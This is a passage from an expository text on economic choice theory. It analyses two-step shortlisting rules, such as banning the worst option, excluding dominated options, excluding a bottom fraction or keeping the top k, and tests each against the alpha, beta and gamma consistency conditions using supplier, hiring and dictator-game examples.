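The absence of cycles distinguishes the model from others that explain the dieter's behaviour. In a model by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, which Borah and Garg use for comparison, a person takes the option she thinks best among those she has the willpower to choose. Suppose that having no cola, a small one and a large one are tempting to degrees 1, 3 and 5, and that she can resist a difference of at most 3. She chooses no cola over a small one, and a small one over a large one, because both differences are 2. From all three she takes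 the small cola, since going without would mean resisting a difference of 4. Borah and Garg's dieter makes the same choices. But between no cola and a large one, the difference is again 4, so she takes the large one, which completes a cycle, whereas Borah and Garg's dieter would go without.

#### How well the model fits behaviour

Borah and Garg suggest that people eliminate options to avoid guilt. In the 2021 revision of their working paper, they add that a person judges guilt against the worst option on the menu. A 500-calorie dessert may seem bad when the worst alternative has 600 calories, but not when it has 2,000. This is plausible as psychology, but it does not fit a rule that always excludes exactly one option, because such a rule uses only the order of the desserts and so permits the 500-calorie dessert in both cases. The size of the calorie gap can matter only if the number of excluded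 options varies from menu to menu, as it can in the more general version of their model.

List's 2007 dictator game provides some evidence. In the version described earlier, with gifts in steps of 50 cents, 71% of dictators gave something, and the median gift was $1. In another version, where dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, only 35% gave anything, and the median gift fell to zero.

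A dictator who wants to keep as much as possible, but will not make the least generous choice available, gives 50 cents in the original version and nothing in the version with taking. The model correctly predicts that giving falls when taking is possible, but the median gift in the original version was $1, twice the predicted amount. Borah and Garg get $1 by assuming that the dictator excludes two options in the original version and only one when taking is possible. That fits the medians better, but the fit is less impressive because the number of excluded options is allowed to vary. The option of taking might also have changed what the dictators thought the experiment was about, and these figures do not distinguish that explanation from a ban on the worst option.

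### Why a pair reverses only once

The agent switched from b to a when d was added to the menu. If both rankings are strict and complete, adding a fifth or sixth option cannot make it switch back to b as long as a is still available.

Suppose the agent takes x from {x, y} but takes y from some larger menu S that contains both. The first choice shows that the constraint ranks x above y. Since the filter permits y in S, S must contain an option z ranked below y. The constraint also ranks z below x, so the filter permits x in S too. The agent took y when both were permitted, so y is better than x on the second objective. Any menu T that contains S also contains z, so the filter permits both x and y in T. The agent may take y or some third option from T, but never x, because y is permitted and better on the second objective.

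For example, if we add an option e with welfare 12 and harm 8.5 to a, b and d, the filter still forbids d, and the agent switches from a to e rather than returning to b.

Borah and Garg prove this property, which they call Weak WARP after the weak axiom of revealed preference. The first ranking must be complete for the property to hold. Bhardwaj and Manocha show that a pair can reverse twice under an incomplete one.

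The switch is always from the option the constraint ranks higher to the one that is better on the second objective. More generally, once there are at least two options, adding another never lowers the welfare of the final choice, because the filter still permits everything it permitted before. Welfare can fall only when a second option joins the first. For example, if a is the only option, the agent takes it and gets 10. If b becomes available, the agent must take b and gets 7. If d is then added, the agent returns to a.

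The limit of one reversal applies to a menu that keeps growing, and most menus don't keep growing. If d is available on some days and not others, the agent will keep alternating between a and b.

### Opposed rankings

When the second objective ranks options in exactly the opposite order to the constraint, and there are at least two options, the filter removes the one the agent wants most. The agent then takes its second choice, which is the second worst by the constraint's ranking. For instance, if welfare always rose with harm, an agent forbidden to take the most harmful option would always take the second most harmful.

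The cake-eater from the introduction is a case of this kind. Smaller pieces are more polite to take, but the guest would rather eat larger ones. The guest moved up from 60 grams to 80 when a 100-gram piece appeared, and would move up to 100 if a 120-gram piece were added. A host who keeps adding larger pieces can get the guest to take as much as the host likes, as long as a still larger piece stays on the plate. Adding smaller pieces to a plate of two or more doesn't change the choice, because only the two largest matter.

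When no two pieces weigh the same, this is the behaviour that Baigent and Gaertner characterise in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*. Their rule differs from a ban on one option only when pieces tie for the largest, because the guest may then take any of them. Lahiri considers only the case without ties and gives two sets of axioms for choosing the second best. He also asks whether people might avoid the best for reasons other than politeness or altruism, which is a fair question because the choices look the same whatever the motive.

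### A veto that comes second

Vázquez Corte reverses the order of the two steps. His agent first finds the options that tie for best on one ranking, then uses a second, strict ranking to eliminate the worst of them. If only one option is best, the agent chooses it without applying the second ranking.

If the first ranking treats all the options as equal, this rule is the ordinary ban on the worst, so it fails alpha in the same way. Vázquez Corte proves that the rule always satisfies beta and gamma and that its pairwise choices never form a cycle. Beta holds because any two options that survive the veto in a menu are joint favourites on the first ranking, and another joint favourite ranks below both on the second. Since these three tie on the first ranking, they either all remain joint favourites when the menu grows or all stop being favourites. If they remain favourites, the original two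 survive the veto again. Otherwise, neither is permissible.

This order of steps makes the choice much harder to influence by adding bad options. Suppose the agent in the harm example first finds the options with the highest welfare, and vetoes the most harmful of them only if several tie. It chooses a from {a, b}, and still chooses a when d is added, because a alone has the highest welfare and the veto is not used. Adding d would matter only if d tied for the highest welfare. If all three options had a welfare of 10, the veto would remove a from {a, b} but d from {a, b, d}, so a would again become permissible when d was added.

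However, the veto is no longer a hard constraint. With the original numbers, a is more harmful than b, but the agent still chooses a because it has higher welfare.

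## Excluding dominated options

A ban on the worst option requires a ranking that covers every pair of options, and often there is none. One supplier may emit less than another but have more accidents, and there may be no agreed way to weigh tonnes against injuries. If one supplier is better on both counts, it dominates the other, and a ≻ c now means that a dominates c. Two options are incomparable if neither dominates the other. The proofs below use three facts about dominance. It is transitive, nothing dominates itself, and whether a dominates c depends only on a and c, not on the rest of the menu.

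"Never choose a dominated option" can mean two rules. The stricter rule forbids every option that another option on the menu dominates. We can call it the maximal filter, because it permits only the maximal options. The milder rule, which Bhardwaj and Manocha study, forbids a dominated option only if it dominates nothing else on the menu. Bhardwaj (2024) calls this the rejection filter in *Essays in Decision Theory*.

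If a ≻ b ≻ c, the maximal filter permits only a, while the rejection filter permits a and b. When the ranking is strict and complete, the maximal filter permits only the best option, leaving no role for the second objective, and the rejection filter bans only the worst. The filters differ from these simpler rules only when some options are incomparable.

### The maximal filter

Suppose three new suppliers bid for an order.

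| Supplier | Emissions (tonnes) | Accidents a year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| b | 6 | 1 | 90 |
| c | 4 | 6 | 80 |

Supplier a dominates c, because it has lower emissions and fewer accidents. Supplier b has the highest emissions and the fewest accidents, so it is incomparable with both. The maximal filter is

F(S) = {x ∈ S : no y ∈ S has y ≻ x},

and from all three bidders it permits a and b.

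This rule needs no exception for a lone option. It also needs no policy on ties, since two suppliers with identical records don't dominate each other. It always permits at least one option from a finite menu. From any starting option, one can keep moving to an option that dominates the current one. Transitivity prevents a return to an earlier option, so the moves must end at an option that nothing dominates. On an infinite menu, every option may be dominated. *Choice functions based on sets of strict partial orders* (De Bock, 2020) gives the example of choosing the highest natural number, where every candidate loses to a larger one.

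Alpha holds because if nothing in a menu dominates x, nothing in a smaller part of that menu does. Gamma holds because anything in S ∪ T that dominates x must be in S or in T, so if x is maximal in both, it is maximal in their union.

The maximal filter satisfies alpha, so it avoids the main weakness of the ban on the worst option. If it forbids c because a dominates c, it will still forbid c no matter how many dirtier and more dangerous suppliers join the bidding.

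Applying the filter twice, or to separate batches and then to all the survivors together, is also harmless. Every forbidden option has a maximal option above it, which we can find by moving upwards as before. By transitivity, that maximal option also dominates whatever the forbidden one dominates, so deleting the forbidden options leaves the permitted set the same. With batches, a maximal option survives its own batch by alpha and then survives the final round. Any other option is eliminated by the final round at the latest, because a maximal option above it reaches that round. The manufacturer's two purchasing offices can therefore both apply this policy without telling each other.

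In *A Simple Model of Two-Stage Maximization*, Horan (2012) says that a filter has the strong superset property if deleting forbidden options doesn't change which options it allows. He cites a standard result that a filter satisfies alpha, gamma and this property exactly when it picks the maximal options of some transitive relation. In the terminology of limited attention, the maximal filter is both an attention filter and a competition filter, while the ban on the worst option is neither.

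### When beta holds

Beta can fail. When only b and c bid, neither dominates the other, so the filter permits both. When a joins, the filter forbids c but still permits b. The traveller's choice showed the same pattern, with Amsterdam as a, Korea as b and Brussels as c.

The traveller's near-ties come from a semiorder, in which one option beats another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, justify thresholds by arguing that few house buyers would let a trivial difference in price keep them from a much better neighbourhood, even if price is their most important criterion. A semiorder is always transitive, so a filter that uses one satisfies alpha and gamma, though it can fail beta, as the traveller's does.

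Beta holds exactly when incomparability is transitive, meaning that if x is incomparable with y, and y with z, then x is incomparable with z. The options then fall into tiers, where options in the same tier are incomparable with each other and each dominates every option in the tiers below. For example, suppliers with official grades of A, B or C form tiers if the constraint uses only the grades. De Bock calls this kind of relation by its usual name, a weak order.

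Tiers are enough for beta to hold. If the filter permits both x and y in a menu S, neither dominates the other, so they are in the same tier. Anything that dominates x in a larger menu comes from a higher tier and therefore also dominates y, so the larger menu permits both or neither. Conversely, if incomparability is not transitive, there are options a, b and c where b is incomparable with both a and c, but a ≻ c. The three suppliers in the table are related in this way, and beta fails for them.

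### Final choices and the rational shortlist method

Like the traveller's, the manufacturer's final choices can violate alpha even though the filter satisfies it. Suppose the manufacturer buys from the cheapest permitted supplier, so that its second objective ranks c first, b second and a last.

| Menu | Permitted | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a, b | b |
| a, c | a | a |
| b, c | b, c | c |
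| a, b, c | a, b | b |

When all three bid, the manufacturer buys from b. If a withdraws, it switches to c, even though b has not changed its offer and the manufacturer was not going to buy from a. Its choices between pairs of bidders also form a cycle, as the traveller's choices did.

This reversal is harder to bring about than one under a ban on the worst option, where anyone who wanted a particular option chosen could add something terrible to the menu. Under the maximal filter, a salesman for b who wants to beat c needs a rival that is better than c in both respects, but is not better than b in both and costs more than b. Unlike the ban on the worst option, the maximal filter can also make the final choice worse on the second objective when a menu of two or more options grows. In this example, adding option a raises the price the manufacturer pays from 80 to 90.

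*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) studies a more general form of this two-step procedure, called the rational shortlist method. An agent applies two relations, P₁ and then P₂, in the same order on every menu. She first eliminates each option that another available option beats under P₁, then chooses the remaining option that no other remaining option beats under P₂. Each relation must be asymmetric, so that two options never beat each other, but neither has to be transitive or complete. The procedure differs from ordinary maximisation only when P₁ is incomplete.

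Manzini and Mariotti give an example with the same structure as the suppliers example. An arbitrator chooses among three allocations, one of which Pareto-dominates another, meaning that it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The dominated allocation is the fairest, the dominating one is the least fair, and the third is in between. The arbitrator first eliminates any dominated allocation, then chooses the fairest of the rest. When all three are available, she chooses the third. If the dominating allocation is unavailable, the fairest is no longer eliminated, so she chooses it. Manzini and Mariotti find this an entirely reasonable way to decide, and they note that Koichi Tadenuma had proposed it for social choice in 2002.

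They prove that an agent's single choices could have come from a rational shortlist method exactly when the choices meet two conditions. The first, Expansion, is gamma for single choices, so an option chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen from their union. The second, Weak WARP, lets the choice between any two options reverse at most once as other options are added, a limit the ban on the worst also obeys. If a diner chooses steak when the only alternative is fish, and still chooses steak when a large selection of pizzas is added, she must not choose fish when only a few of those pizzas are added.

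A ban on dominated options obeys Weak WARP. Suppose the agent takes x from {x, y} and also from a larger menu T that contains both. Nothing in T dominates x, so the filter permits x in every menu between the two. She took x over y either because x dominates y, in which case the filter removes y whenever x is present, or because x is better on the second objective. In either case, she won't take y from any of these menus.

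Under Expansion, an option that wins every pairwise choice cannot lose in the full menu. In the harm example, the ban on the worst made such an option lose, so no rational shortlist method could have generated those choices. Under a complete ranking, a ban on the worst never produces cycles among pairs, so an observer who sees a clear cycle can rule out that ban, but not a ban on dominated options.

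Manzini and Mariotti cite two studies that found such cycles. In a 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 64% of subjects showed at least one cycle among only three alternatives. In Thomas Waite's 2001 study, gray jays could collect one raisin from a 28 cm tube, two from a 42 cm tube or three from a 56 cm tube. All the birds preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one to three, and a quarter were consistently intransitive. A bird would choose in a cycle if it ruled out any tube with at least two raisins fewer than another and then took the shorter tube. Such a bird would take the two raisins if offered all three tubes. Pairwise choices alone aren't enough to establish that the birds reason this way, since other procedures also produce cycles.

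#### What an observer can recover

When choices satisfy both conditions, Manzini and Mariotti show how to construct suitable relations. P₁ places x above y if the agent never chooses y when x is available, and P₂ places x above y if the agent chooses x from the pair. In the supplier example, P₁ correctly places a above c. It also places b above a, because the manufacturer never buys from a when b bids. But b does not dominate a; the manufacturer chose b over a on price, which is the second objective. The two relations therefore reproduce all the purchases, but P₁ includes a comparison that the constraint did not decide.

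The constructed P₁ isn't transitive, since it places b above a and a above c but does not compare b with c. Horan's version of the model requires both relations to be transitive, as dominance is. He notes that also requiring the second relation to be complete would not restrict behaviour further. His model therefore covers exactly the final choices that a maximal filter followed by a strict second objective can produce.

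Horan shows that transitivity adds two conditions to those of Manzini and Mariotti. One of them, Choice Symmetry, applies when two options beat the same members of a menu in pairwise choices and lose to the same members. If the agent chooses one of these options when it is added to the menu, she must choose the other when it is added instead.

An intransitive first step can violate Choice Symmetry. Suppose the menu is {u, v}, and that p and q each beat u and lose to v in pairs. In the first step, u eliminates v and v eliminates q, but u does not eliminate q. From {u, v, q}, the first step leaves only u. From {u, v, p}, it leaves u and p, and the agent chooses p because p beats u. If the first-step relation were transitive, u would also eliminate q, so q could not beat u in a pair.

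Horan also proves that choices from menus of two and three options determine everything in the model that affects behaviour. With ten possible options, an observer would need at most 165 such choices to predict the 848 choices from larger menus.

### The rejection filter

Bhardwaj and Manocha argue that the maximal filter often leaves too few options to compare on the second objective. They describe a journal editor who rejects some papers after reading only the abstracts. Her ranking at that stage is incomplete, and she doesn't want to lose a good paper, so she uses the rejection filter. Under the maximal filter, one outstanding abstract could eliminate every other paper in its field before a referee had read any of them.

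This restraint makes the filter violate alpha whenever a ≻ b ≻ c, because on those three options it is equivalent to the ban on the worst.

Beta also fails, as the three suppliers show. The filter permits both b and c when they are the only bidders. When a joins, the filter forbids c, because a dominates c and c dominates nothing, but it still permits b. As with the maximal filter, beta holds exactly when the options fall into tiers. If a menu spans more than one tier, every permitted option has something below it and so stays permitted when options are added. If all the options on a menu are in one tier, the filter treats them alike whatever is added.

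Gamma holds. Suppose the filter permits x in both S and T. If x dominates an option in either menu, it also dominates that option in S ∪ T, so the filter permits x there. If x dominates nothing in either menu, the filter must have permitted it because nothing in S or T dominates it. Then nothing in S ∪ T dominates x, so the filter permits it there too.

#### The hiring example

Bhardwaj and Manocha's main example is a university department with four applicants, x, y, z and w. The committee first screens them on publications, where z is best, x is next and w is last, while y works in another field and cannot be compared with the other three. The committee then hires the best remaining applicant on an overall ranking, which is x, y, z, w from best to worst.

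| Applicants | Rejected on publications | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | none | x |
| x, y, z | x | y |
| x, y, z, w | w | x |
| x, z | x | z |
| y, z | none | y |
| x, z, w | w | x |

The committee first chooses x. When z applies, it rejects x and chooses y, because z has better publications and x ranks above nobody. When w also applies, x ranks above somebody, so the committee chooses x again. Neither z nor w gets the job, and the committee's opinion of x and y never changes.

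The table also contains both ways of violating the weak axiom. The first is a cycle, since the committee hires x over y, y over z, and z over x. The second is that z wins when paired with either x or w, but the committee hires x from {x, z, w}. Neither a rational shortlist method nor Borah and Garg's procedure can produce both violations.

An observer who sees only the hiring decisions can work out much of the ranking by publications. Adding w to {x, z} changes the choice from z to x. The committee chooses z over w when they are the only two applicants, so w cannot have caused z to be rejected and must instead have prevented x from being rejected. Therefore x ranks above w on publications, and z ranks above x, since otherwise x would not have been rejected from {x, z}. The observer can't tell whether y ranks above w, because the committee would make the same hires from all eleven menus of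 two or more applicants either way.

#### Four conditions

Bhardwaj and Manocha use inferences like these to define when choices reveal that one option dominates another. They then show that an agent's choices could have come from a rejection filter followed by a complete second relation exactly when four conditions hold:

- Never Chosen, the condition on options that lose every pairwise choice, as in Borah and Garg's model.
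- A weak form of contraction consistency: if the agent takes p or q from a menu with other options in it, then at least one of those others can be removed without her choice moving to anything except p or q.
- No cycles in revealed dominance: if her choices reveal that p₁ dominates p₂, p₂ dominates p₃, and so on down to pₙ, then she takes p₁ over pₙ in a pair.
- Reject-WARP: if she takes p from a menu in which revealed dominance does not get q rejected, then she never takes q from a menu in which it does not get p rejected.

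The contraction condition ensures that an observer can trace every switch to the addition of one particular option, as with z and w. Reject-WARP applies the weak axiom of revealed preference to the options that survive the filter.

These conditions allow the second relation to contain cycles. Ranking options by a quantity such as welfare can't produce a cycle, so a maximiser must satisfy a stronger version of Reject-WARP that applies to chains of any length. The hiring committee satisfies it because its overall ranking is transitive.

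#### Why a pair reverses at most twice

The limit of two reversals follows from how an option's status changes as the menu grows. Suppose the agent prefers p to q because p is better on the second objective. She then takes q only when the filter forbids p. The filter may permit p at first because p is incomparable with everything else on the menu. It forbids p once the menu gains an option that dominates p, and permits p again once the menu gains an option that p dominates. The filter never forbids p after that, because p still dominates that option however much the menu grows.

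As options are added, p can therefore be forbidden during only one unbroken stretch, and the agent can choose q only during that stretch. She can switch from p to q and back to p, but she can't then return to q.

The same reasoning explains the lower limits for the other filters. Under the maximal filter, a permitted option can become forbidden but can't then become permitted again, so the choice can only move from p to q. Under the ban on the worst option, it can only move from q to p.

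Bhardwaj and Manocha (2025), in *A model of rejection-based decision making*, cite several experiments in which people's choices reversed twice. They maintain that rejection can explain such patterns, and they know of no other shortlisting procedure that allows a double reversal. Psychologists explain single reversals by the compromise effect, in which a new option makes the previous choice look extreme, and the decoy effect, in which it makes a rival look better. In the two-decoy effect, the choice reverses again because a second decoy favours the original choice and cancels out the first.

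The model can reproduce the sequence of choices, but not always for the psychologists' reason. The standard decoy is worse than y in every respect but not worse than x in every respect. Suppose a shopper chooses x over y, and neither is better in every respect. A filter that rejects only options worse than another in every respect forbids the decoy and still permits x and y, so the shopper still chooses x. Suppose the shopper would also choose x over the decoy in a pair. For adding the decoy to x and y to cause a switch to y, the constraint's ranking must place x above y and y above the decoy. The model therefore needs a ranking that places x above y even though x is not better in every respect.

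#### Rejecting more than once

The 2025 paper also finds that agents who apply the rejection filter repeatedly end up with exactly the maximal options. No round removes a maximal option. As long as the menu contains an option dominated by another, we can move down from it until we reach one that dominates nothing. By transitivity, that option is also dominated, so the next round rejects it.

Who gets the job can therefore depend on the number of rounds. With all four applicants, one round rejects w, and the committee hires x. A second round would reject x, leaving y and z, and the committee would hire y. A department that uses the rejection filter therefore has to specify that screening happens only once. This isn't necessary with the maximal filter, because repeating it doesn't change the result.

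### Dominance by mixtures

A further version forbids an option when a lottery over the available options is better than it in every respect, even if no single option is. Suppose each option gives one payoff if it rains and another if it doesn't. Option x pays 0.4 either way, option r pays 1 in rain and 0 otherwise, and option s pays 0 in rain and 1 otherwise:

x = (0.4, 0.4), r = (1, 0), s = (0, 1).

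Neither r nor s dominates x, since each is worse than x in one kind of weather. But tossing a fair coin between them gives an expected payoff of 0.5 in both kinds of weather, which is more than x's 0.4. Any lottery that gives r a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and s the rest, also beats x in both.

The rule permits x when r is the only other option. Every lottery over x and r averages at most 0.4 in dry weather, so none beats x in both dry weather and rain. The rule also permits x when s is the only other option, because every lottery over x and s averages at most 0.4 in rain. But it forbids x when r and s are both available, so Gamma fails. Alpha holds because any lottery over the options in a small menu is also a lottery over the options in any larger menu that contains it, so a forbidden option stays forbidden when others are added.

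The rule always permits at least one option from a finite menu. A lottery's average payoff across the two kinds of weather can't exceed the highest such average among the options in it, so no lottery does better in both kinds of weather than the option with the highest average on the menu.

Gamma held for both earlier filters because they compare options one pair at a time. De Bock calls a filter binary if it satisfies Sen's formula, which determines which options survive in a larger menu from which survive in pairs. The maximal filter is binary, but the mixture rule is not, because r and s can eliminate x together when neither can alone.

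The failure is easier to understand if the two kinds of weather are weighted by probability. Suppose the members of a committee disagree about the chance of rain, and the committee permits an option if at least one member thinks it has the highest expected payoff. A member who puts the chance of rain at 30% values r at 0.3, and so supports x when the only alternative is r. A member who puts it at 70% values s at 0.3, and so supports x when the only alternative is s. When all three options are available, the first member prefers s and the second prefers r, each valuing their preferred option at 0.7. No member supports x, because r or s is worth at least 0.5 whatever the chance of rain.

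If the committee agreed on a single probability, mixtures would make no difference. A lottery's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of its options, so it can beat x only if one of those options already does. De Bock calls a related property mixingness and shows that, among the orderings he studies, it holds exactly for weak orders, which sort options into tiers.

The failure of gamma also depends on using lotteries to forbid options without listing them on the menu. If the agent can toss a coin, it could choose a lottery, so we could list the lotteries as options and apply the ordinary maximal filter to expected payoffs. Gamma would then hold. One menu would contain all the lotteries over x and r, and the other all those over x and s. Their union would not contain a coin toss between r and s, so nothing in it would dominate x.

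Without that change, the final choice can reverse in a way that no rational shortlist method allows. Suppose the second objective ranks x first, r second and s last. The agent chooses x over r and over s, but when all three are available, the rule forbids x and the agent chooses r.

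## Excluding a bottom fraction, or all but a fixed number

A ban on the worst option removes half of a menu of two but only one per cent of a menu of 100. Someone who wants the constraint to matter as much on long menus as on short ones might forbid a fraction of the options instead. For a menu of n options with a strict and complete ranking, and a fraction q between 0 and 1, the fraction filter is

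F(S) = S without its ⌊qn⌋ lowest-ranked options,

where ⌊qn⌋ is qn rounded down to a whole number.

Some procedures produce such a rule without mentioning fractions. Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues (2018), in *Good Enough*, mention the common practice of choosing an arbitrator by having the two parties take turns striking names from a list. If there are seven names, each party strikes three, so either party can rule out the three it likes least. A ban on the bottom half would remove the same three names.

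### Four options and three failures

Let r ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z, and suppose the filter forbids the bottom half.

| Menu | Number forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | 1 | x |
| x, y, z | 1 | x, y |
| r, y, z | 1 | r, y |
| r, x, y, z | 2 | r, x |

Alpha fails because the filter permits y in {x, y, z} but not in {x, y}. Beta fails because the filter permits both x and y in {x, y, z}, but permits x and not y in {r, x, y, z}. Gamma fails because the filter permits y in {x, y, z} and in {r, y, z}, but not in their union, {r, x, y, z}. The ban on the worst option failed only alpha, and the maximal filter could fail only beta.

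With a smaller fraction, the same failures still occur, but only on larger menus. A filter that excludes the bottom tenth forbids nothing on menus of nine or fewer, so anyone who tested it only on such menus would find it consistent. Suppose v is the dirtiest of nine suppliers. The filter permits all nine, but when a cleaner supplier joins, it forbids v and still permits the other eight, so beta fails. If an eleventh supplier, dirtier than v, then joins, the filter forbids the newcomer and permits v again, so alpha fails. Gamma fails if v appears on one list with five cleaner suppliers and on another with four different cleaner suppliers. The filter permits v on each list but forbids it on the combined list of ten.

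### Why additions can help or hurt

Suppose m options on the menu rank above y and j rank below it, so that n = m + j + 1. The filter permits y when j is at least ⌊qn⌋. Because j is a whole number, this is the same as requiring j + 1 > qn. Substituting for n and rearranging gives

qm < (1 − q)(j + 1).

Under the fraction filter, adding an option better than y raises m and can make y forbidden, while adding a worse one raises j and can make y permissible. Under the ban on the worst, the number of options above y matters only if y has nothing below it. Under the maximal filter, options below y never matter. The fraction filter depends on both numbers, so it has the weaknesses of both rules.

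The fraction q determines how many worse options it takes to offset a better one. When q is a half, the condition reduces to m ≤ j, so one worse option offsets one better option. When q is a tenth, the condition becomes m < 9(j + 1), so each worse option offsets nine better ones. When q is nine tenths, it takes nine worse options to offset one better option.

Whatever the fraction, all three conditions fail if there are enough options. For alpha, if y ranks last among enough options, the filter forbids it. Adding enough worse options makes y permitted, and removing them makes it forbidden again, which violates alpha.

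A counterexample to beta starts with a menu where the filter permits both y and x, the option just above y, then adds better options one at a time until the filter forbids y. The filter still permits x, because x has the same number of options above it as y had one step earlier, and more below it. A counterexample to gamma splits the options above y in the final menu into two groups. The filter permits y in a menu that combines either group with y and the same worse options, but forbids y in the union of those two menus.

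### No limit on reversals

The harm to final choices is also greater than under the earlier filters. Suppose the manufacturer rules out the dirtier half of its bidders, rounded down, and buys from the cheapest of the rest. Supplier x is cleaner than y but charges 100, while y charges 80. Other suppliers then join one at a time, all charging more than 100.

| Latest bidder | Permitted | Purchase from |
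|---|---|---|
| none (only x and y bid) | x | x |
| z, dirtier than y | x, y | y |
| r, cleaner than x | r, x | x |
| w, dirtier than y | r, x, y | y |
| s, cleaner than x | r, s, x | x |

The choice between x and y switches with every new bid as long as dirtier and cleaner bidders keep alternating. As a menu grows, the choice between two given options can reverse only once under the ban on the worst or the maximal filter, and at most twice under the rejection filter. A third reversal would therefore rule out all three procedures.

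Under the ban on the worst option, y's salesman could get y accepted by arranging for a dirtier rival to bid, and x's salesman could not counter this. Excluding a bottom fraction lets x's salesman respond by arranging a clean but expensive bid, so the outcome depends on who adds the last bidder.

None of this appears when only two options are available. If q is at least a half, the filter removes the lower-ranked option from every pair, so pairwise choices follow the constraint's ranking. If q is less than a half, the filter removes neither option, so pairwise choices follow the second objective. In both cases pairwise choices never form a cycle, and an observer who saw only them would conclude that the manufacturer maximises a single quantity, either cleanliness (if q is a half) or cheapness (if q is a third).

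### Excluding the lowest k

A rule can instead forbid the k worst options, where k is a fixed number. This requires a convention for menus that have k or fewer options. If the rule permits only the best option on those menus, then on any menu it permits an option exactly when that option is the best available or has at least k options below it. With k = 1, this is the ban on the worst option.

Alpha fails for the same reason as before. With k = 2 and a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, the filter permits a and b when all four options are available, but only a when d is removed.

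Beta holds. If the filter permits two options in a menu, the lower one is not the best, so it must have at least k options below it. The higher one has more. Adding options cannot reduce either number, so the filter permits both in every larger menu.

Gamma also holds. Suppose the filter permits x in two menus. If x has at least k options below it in either menu, it has at least k below it in the union. Otherwise x is the best option in both menus, and therefore in the union.

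These proofs depend on the convention for short menus. Suppose the rule instead permits everything when the menu has k or fewer options. With k = 2 and r ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z, it permits both x and y in {x, y} but only x in {x, y, z}, so beta fails. It also permits y in {x, y} and in {r, y} but not in {r, x, y}, so gamma fails. Under this exception, an option can become forbidden merely because the menu has grown long enough for the rule to apply.

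In Vázquez Corte's two-step procedure, the partner can veto one pizza. He leaves vetoes of several pizzas for future work. If the partner's ranking is strict and the diner likes all the pizzas equally, one way to define such a veto is to exclude the k pizzas the partner ranks lowest, and the same two proofs apply.

### Keeping the top k

The other fixed-number rule keeps the k highest-ranked options and forbids the rest. It permits an option exactly when fewer than k others rank above it, so it permits every option on a menu of k or fewer without needing a special case.

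Alpha holds, because removing options cannot increase the number of options ranked above any that remains. Beta and gamma hold when k = 1, since the filter then permits only the best option, but both fail for any larger k. Suppose k = 2 and r ≻ x ≻ y. The filter permits both x and y in {x, y} but excludes y and still permits x in {r, x, y}, which violates beta. It also permits y in both {x, y} and {r, y} but not in their union, which violates gamma. For larger k, adding the same k − 2 top-ranked options to each of these menus produces the same violations.

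| Filter | An option is permissible when | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the lowest k | it is the best, or at least k rank below it | fails | holds | holds |
| Keep the top k, for k ≥ 2 | fewer than k rank above it | holds | fails | fails |
| Exclude the bottom fraction q | qm < (1 − q)(j + 1) | fails | fails | fails |

Under either fixed-number rule, a growing menu can reverse the choice between two options at most once. Suppose the constraint ranks x above y, and y is better on the second objective. If the rule excludes the lowest k, once y has k options below it, the filter permits both x and y from then on, so the agent never chooses x over y again. If the rule keeps the top k, once k options rank above y, the filter forbids y from then on, so the agent never chooses y again. If x is instead better on the second objective, the agent never chooses y while x is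 available, because both filters permit x whenever they permit y.

The rules also differ in whether they are safe to apply more than once. If two purchasing offices in turn keep the three cleanest suppliers, the second office removes nobody. If each excludes the dirtier half, a list of twelve shrinks to six and then to three. Keeping the top k also gives the same result whether the options are filtered in batches or all at once. Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız (2019), in *Lexicographic Choice Under Variable Capacity Constraints*, note that any filter has this property, called path independence, if it satisfies alpha and permits k options whenever at least k are available.

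If dictators want to keep as much as possible, none of the three rules explains the dictator game results. To match the median gifts, Borah and Garg had to exclude two options from the original list of gifts but only one from the longer list that included taking $1. Excluding the lowest k options removes the same number from both lists, excluding a bottom fraction removes at least as many from the longer list, and keeping only the top k removes more from the longer list.

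#### Two finalists and a winner

Bajraj and Ülkü (2015), in *Choosing two finalists and the winner*, study the case k = 2, where the agent shortlists the top two options on one ranking and then picks a winner using another. An observer sees only the winner. They characterise the choices this procedure can produce, but leave longer shortlists as an open question.

Suppose the manufacturer shortlists the two cleanest suppliers and buys from the cheaper one. Let r be the cleanest and most expensive, y the dirtiest and cheapest, and x in between on both. The manufacturer buys from y when the only other bidder is x or r. When all three bid, y misses the shortlist and the manufacturer buys from x. Since y is chosen over each of the others in pairs but not from the full menu, these choices violate the Expansion condition of the rational shortlist method.

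With three bidders, shortlisting two is the same as excluding the worst. With two bidders, excluding the worst leaves only the cleaner one, so pairwise choices reveal the ranking by cleanliness, whereas the shortlist keeps both, so pairwise choices reveal the ranking by price. Under the shortlist rule, even a complete record of purchases would not reveal which of the two cleanest suppliers overall is cleaner, because both make the shortlist whenever they bid.

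### What distinguishes the top k from other shortlists

Alpha, beta and gamma are not enough to identify a rule that keeps the top two. *Choosing the two finalists* (Eliaz, Richter and Rubinstein, 2011) gives axioms for that rule and for two others that also choose at most two options. One chooses the best and the worst options on a single ordering. The other chooses the best option on each of two orderings, such as the cleanest supplier and the cheapest.

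Choosing the two extremes satisfies and fails the same conditions as keeping the top two. An option that is first or last in a menu is still first or last in any smaller menu that contains it, so alpha holds. If a ≻ b ≻ c, the rule permits b in {a, b} and in {b, c} but not in their union, so gamma fails. Beta fails because the rule permits both a and b in {a, b}, but permits a and not b when c is added. Choosing the best on each of two orderings also satisfies alpha, but it can fail beta and gamma because it chooses the two extremes when the second ordering is the reverse of the first.

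Chambers and Yenmez (2018), in *A simple characterization of responsive choice*, show what else is necessary. Their work belongs to matching theory, where the typical chooser is a school that has k seats and a priority order over applicants. As Doğan and colleagues state one of their results, a filter keeps the top k options of some ranking, for some fixed k, exactly when it meets two conditions:

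- Capacity-filling: there is a number k such that the filter permits exactly k options from any menu with at least k, and every option from a smaller menu.
- The weaker axiom of revealed preference: if the filter permits a and forbids b in one menu, then in any other menu that contains both, it permits b only if it also permits a.

A rule that permits only the best and worst options meets the first condition but not the second. If a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, the rule permits c and forbids b when the options are {a, b, c}, but permits b and forbids c when they are {b, c, d}.

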